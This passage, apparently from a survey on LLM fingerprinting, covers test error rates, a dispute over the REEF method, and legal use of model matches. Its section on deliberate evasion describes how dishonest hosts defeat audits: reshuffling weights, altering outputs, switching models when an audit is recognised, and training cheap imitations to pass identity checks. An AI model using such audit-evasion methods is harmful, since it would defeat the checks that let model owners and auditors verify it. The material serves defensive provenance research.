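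The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain. LeaFBench has more than 1,600 pairs of unrelated models, but they all come from just 21 pairings of seven base models. If REEF wrongly flagged 2% of unrelated models outside the benchmark, only 24% of its flags in the first example would be correct, instead of 39%.

A second test can make a flag much more reliable. If the auditor runs ZeroPrint on the 162 models that REEF flagged, and the two tests' errors are independent, ZeroPrint will flag about 23 of the 63 derivatives and one of the 99 unrelated models. Of the models flagged by both, 96% will be derivatives. But requiring both flags catches only 23 of the original 100 derivatives.

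Two tests on the same weights may not make independent mistakes. If whatever caused REEF's false matches also led ZeroPrint to flag 30 of the 99 unrelated models, only 23 of the 53 models flagged by both tests would be correct matches. That is 43%, barely better than REEF alone. Shared training data can raise both hidden-state similarity and the overlap in likely next words, while a shared random seed can raise the scores of several weight comparisons at once. An auditor would do better to pair a weight comparison with a likelihood test, because their false matches can have different causes.

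Exact p-values have a similar limit, because they don't include the chance that somebody mislabelled a file. If mislabelling produces a false match for one innocent model in 1,000, a match can multiply the odds of copying by no more than about 1,000, even if the p-value is below 10⁻³⁰⁸.

### The disagreement over REEF

Wu and colleagues, who developed TensorGuard, reported that REEF could barely distinguish related models from unrelated ones. That is hard to reconcile with REEF's AUC of 0.896 on LeaFBench. They compared Llama 3.2 3B with a fine-tuned derivative, with the smaller Llama 3.2 1B and with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, and the three heatmaps of similarity scores looked much alike. They blamed safetensors, the file format that most developers now use to distribute models.

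A safetensors file lists names and shapes, followed by the raw numbers. Once those numbers are loaded, the model performs the same calculation whatever file they came from, so the format could matter only through a loading error. REEF has also worked on public models in other studies. *Beyond QA Matching* ran it on 34 checkpoints from Hugging Face and reports AUCs of 0.951 and 0.968. In tests by Xu and Sheng, it picked the right base model for all 48 derivatives, though from only six families. A researcher could settle whether the format matters by saving one model in two formats and comparing the scores.

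More likely, REEF gives nearly every pair of recent models a high score. Tang and colleagues ran it on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718, and no unrelated pair scored below 0.5. Scores this close can look similar on a heatmap, but the AUC depends only on their order. If every related pair scored 0.84 and every unrelated pair 0.72, the AUC would be 1.

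The heatmaps also included only one unrelated model, Qwen2.5 7B. A high score for Llama 3.2 1B would have been reasonable because Meta made both small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B.

The choice of models doesn't explain everything. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who developed REEF, found in their main experiment that derivatives of Llama 2 7B averaged 0.96 across layers and unrelated models averaged 0.24. But on LeaFBench, Llama 2 7B was REEF's worst source model, with an AUC of 0.750, while Mistral 7B had an AUC of 1.

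A few faulty runs may explain the Llama 2 7B result. The AUC is the average share of derivatives that a test finds as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 100%, and for Llama 2 7B it was 75%. *SoK* also gives a score for false positive rates up to 5%, which implies an average share of about 75% in that range too. Loosening the threshold therefore found hardly any more derivatives, so roughly a quarter of them must have scored below almost every unrelated model. Heavy fine-tuning would more probably have put them in the middle. This is an inference from two summary figures, and checking the individual scores would confirm or refute it.

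Wu and colleagues probably reported their observations correctly but misidentified the cause. REEF can still narrow the search for a suspect model's parent. In *Beyond QA Matching*, it ranked the true parent among the top three candidates for 21 of 22 suspects. But a threshold taken from one set of models may fail on another.

### Deliberate evasion

A developer with something to hide can change a model or the service that runs it. Each kind of change affects different evidence:

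| Change | Evidence it tends to weaken | Evidence more likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive retraining | Exact signatures, likelihood gaps, text tests | Matching of hidden units, invariants of the weights |
| Rearranging or rescaling weights without changing the model's behaviour | Number-by-number comparison of weights | Invariants, aligned weights, all output tests |
| Altering the outputs | Text, logprobs and rankings | Everything computed from the weights |
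| Sending some requests to another model | Every test that uses the API | Everything computed from the weights, if the investigator can get them |

The simple disguises in LeaFBench, which rewrote the auditor's questions or added noise to the logits, did little to weaken detection. TRAP's AUC was 0.767 under these disguises and 0.762 with ordinary role-playing prompts. A determined opponent does much better. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprints that an owner can check through text alone, most of which the owner plants before release. The attacker was a dishonest host who knew how each method worked but didn't know the owner's secret prompts. Eight of the ten fingerprints failed on every prompt, and the other two failed on 94% and 65% of prompts, while the models stayed useful to ordinary customers.

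Nasery and colleagues did not attack tests that use weights, activations or logits. Their methods also depend on controlling the service. They would not help a developer who has released the weights, because an investigator can download the model and run it privately.

A host can also switch models when it recognises an audit. *Trust from afar*, which tested audits on GPT-2, concludes that no statistical test alone can rule this out. It proposes that the provider commit to one model in advance and attach a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, which shows cryptographically that the committed model produced the reply and reveals nothing else about the model. The proof would expose a switch, but it would not show where the committed model came from.

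Some services combine several models for legitimate reasons. *SoK* warns that replies from the other models can then dilute a stolen model's fingerprint. A match would also not show which model was the derivative or how much it contributed to the answer.

### Imitation and false claims

A provider that sells a cheap model as an expensive one wants the two to match when tested. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) trained weaker models, at low cost, to pass for stronger ones. The imitations consistently passed representative text-only identity checks and still answered ordinary questions acceptably.

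Zhang, Li and Wang also prove that a limited adjustment to a weaker model cannot make it match a stronger one on every input. The proof covers a single weight matrix, not a whole network. In practice, an imitation needs to match only on the kinds of question an auditor is likely to ask, so a short, public list of questions offers little protection. Their imitator knew the kinds of question to expect but not the exact questions.

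A dishonest accuser can also misuse an intrinsic fingerprint, because it identifies a set of weights but not who trained them. *iSeal* (2025) points out that anyone with access to the weights can therefore claim to own the model, and an open-weight model's weights are available to everyone. *iSeal* proposes planting a secret during training, so that only the original trainer can make a valid claim, and having a judge assign the questions for the check. This does not protect models that are already public.

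An accuser could also pick evidence that unrelated models will match. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that such models may answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge. Xu and colleagues say earlier fingerprints that compare models' general behaviour are susceptible to false claims. They cite FIT-Print, which reduces this risk by tying the fingerprint to a specific target.

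Running many tests can produce a false match even when nobody is dishonest. With 20 independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, an innocent model has an 18% chance of matching on at least one. An independent expert can guard against this by choosing the tests, prompts and thresholds before examining the suspect model, and by running the same tests on unrelated models.

### From a match to a legal case

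Even a correct match proves only that two models are related. If two companies each fine-tune Llama 2, their models will match even though neither company took anything from the other. An investigator can check for a shared base model by including public base models in the comparison. Suppose fine-tuning moves one model's weights 3 units from Llama 2 and the other's 4 units, in unrelated directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the two models are 5 units apart, so each is closer to Llama 2 than to the other. If the second model had instead started from the first and moved 4 units in an unrelated direction, it would be closer to the first model (4 units) than to Llama 2 (5 units).

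Most similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they can't show which model came first. Release dates help, but a company can train a model long before releasing it. A developer that trained a model itself should also have earlier checkpoints, training logs and computing bills, which someone who copied only the finished weights would not have.

A match also doesn't show that a developer lacked permission. Many open-weight licences allow derivatives on certain conditions, such as Meta's rule that they keep "Llama 3" in their names. A match between Llama 3 and a model with an unrelated name could help to prove a breach, but a match with a properly named derivative would prove only what its developer had already disclosed. Licence information is also often missing. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 37% of publicly released models provided it in July 2024.

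A court would also have to decide whether copyright, trade-secret law or a contract protects the weights. Distillation through an API raises different legal questions, because the student's developer receives the teacher's answers but not its weights.

This kind of evidence had a practical effect in the Llama3-V affair. *SoK* credits fingerprinting with revealing that a Stanford student group had plagiarised MiniCPM, and Nasery and colleagues write that public scrutiny using text-based fingerprints led to Llama3-V's withdrawal. The developers admitted the violation, so the outcome did not depend on a judge's view of the test's error rates.

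On LeaFBench's figures, REEF flags 63.4% of derivatives and 1% of unrelated models, so a flag is about 63 times as likely if the suspect model is a derivative. If the accused denies everything, an expert witness could report that ratio, along with the doubts about the 1%, but should avoid turning a score directly into a probability of theft. The probability of copying also depends on the other evidence, including whether the accused ever had access to the weights.
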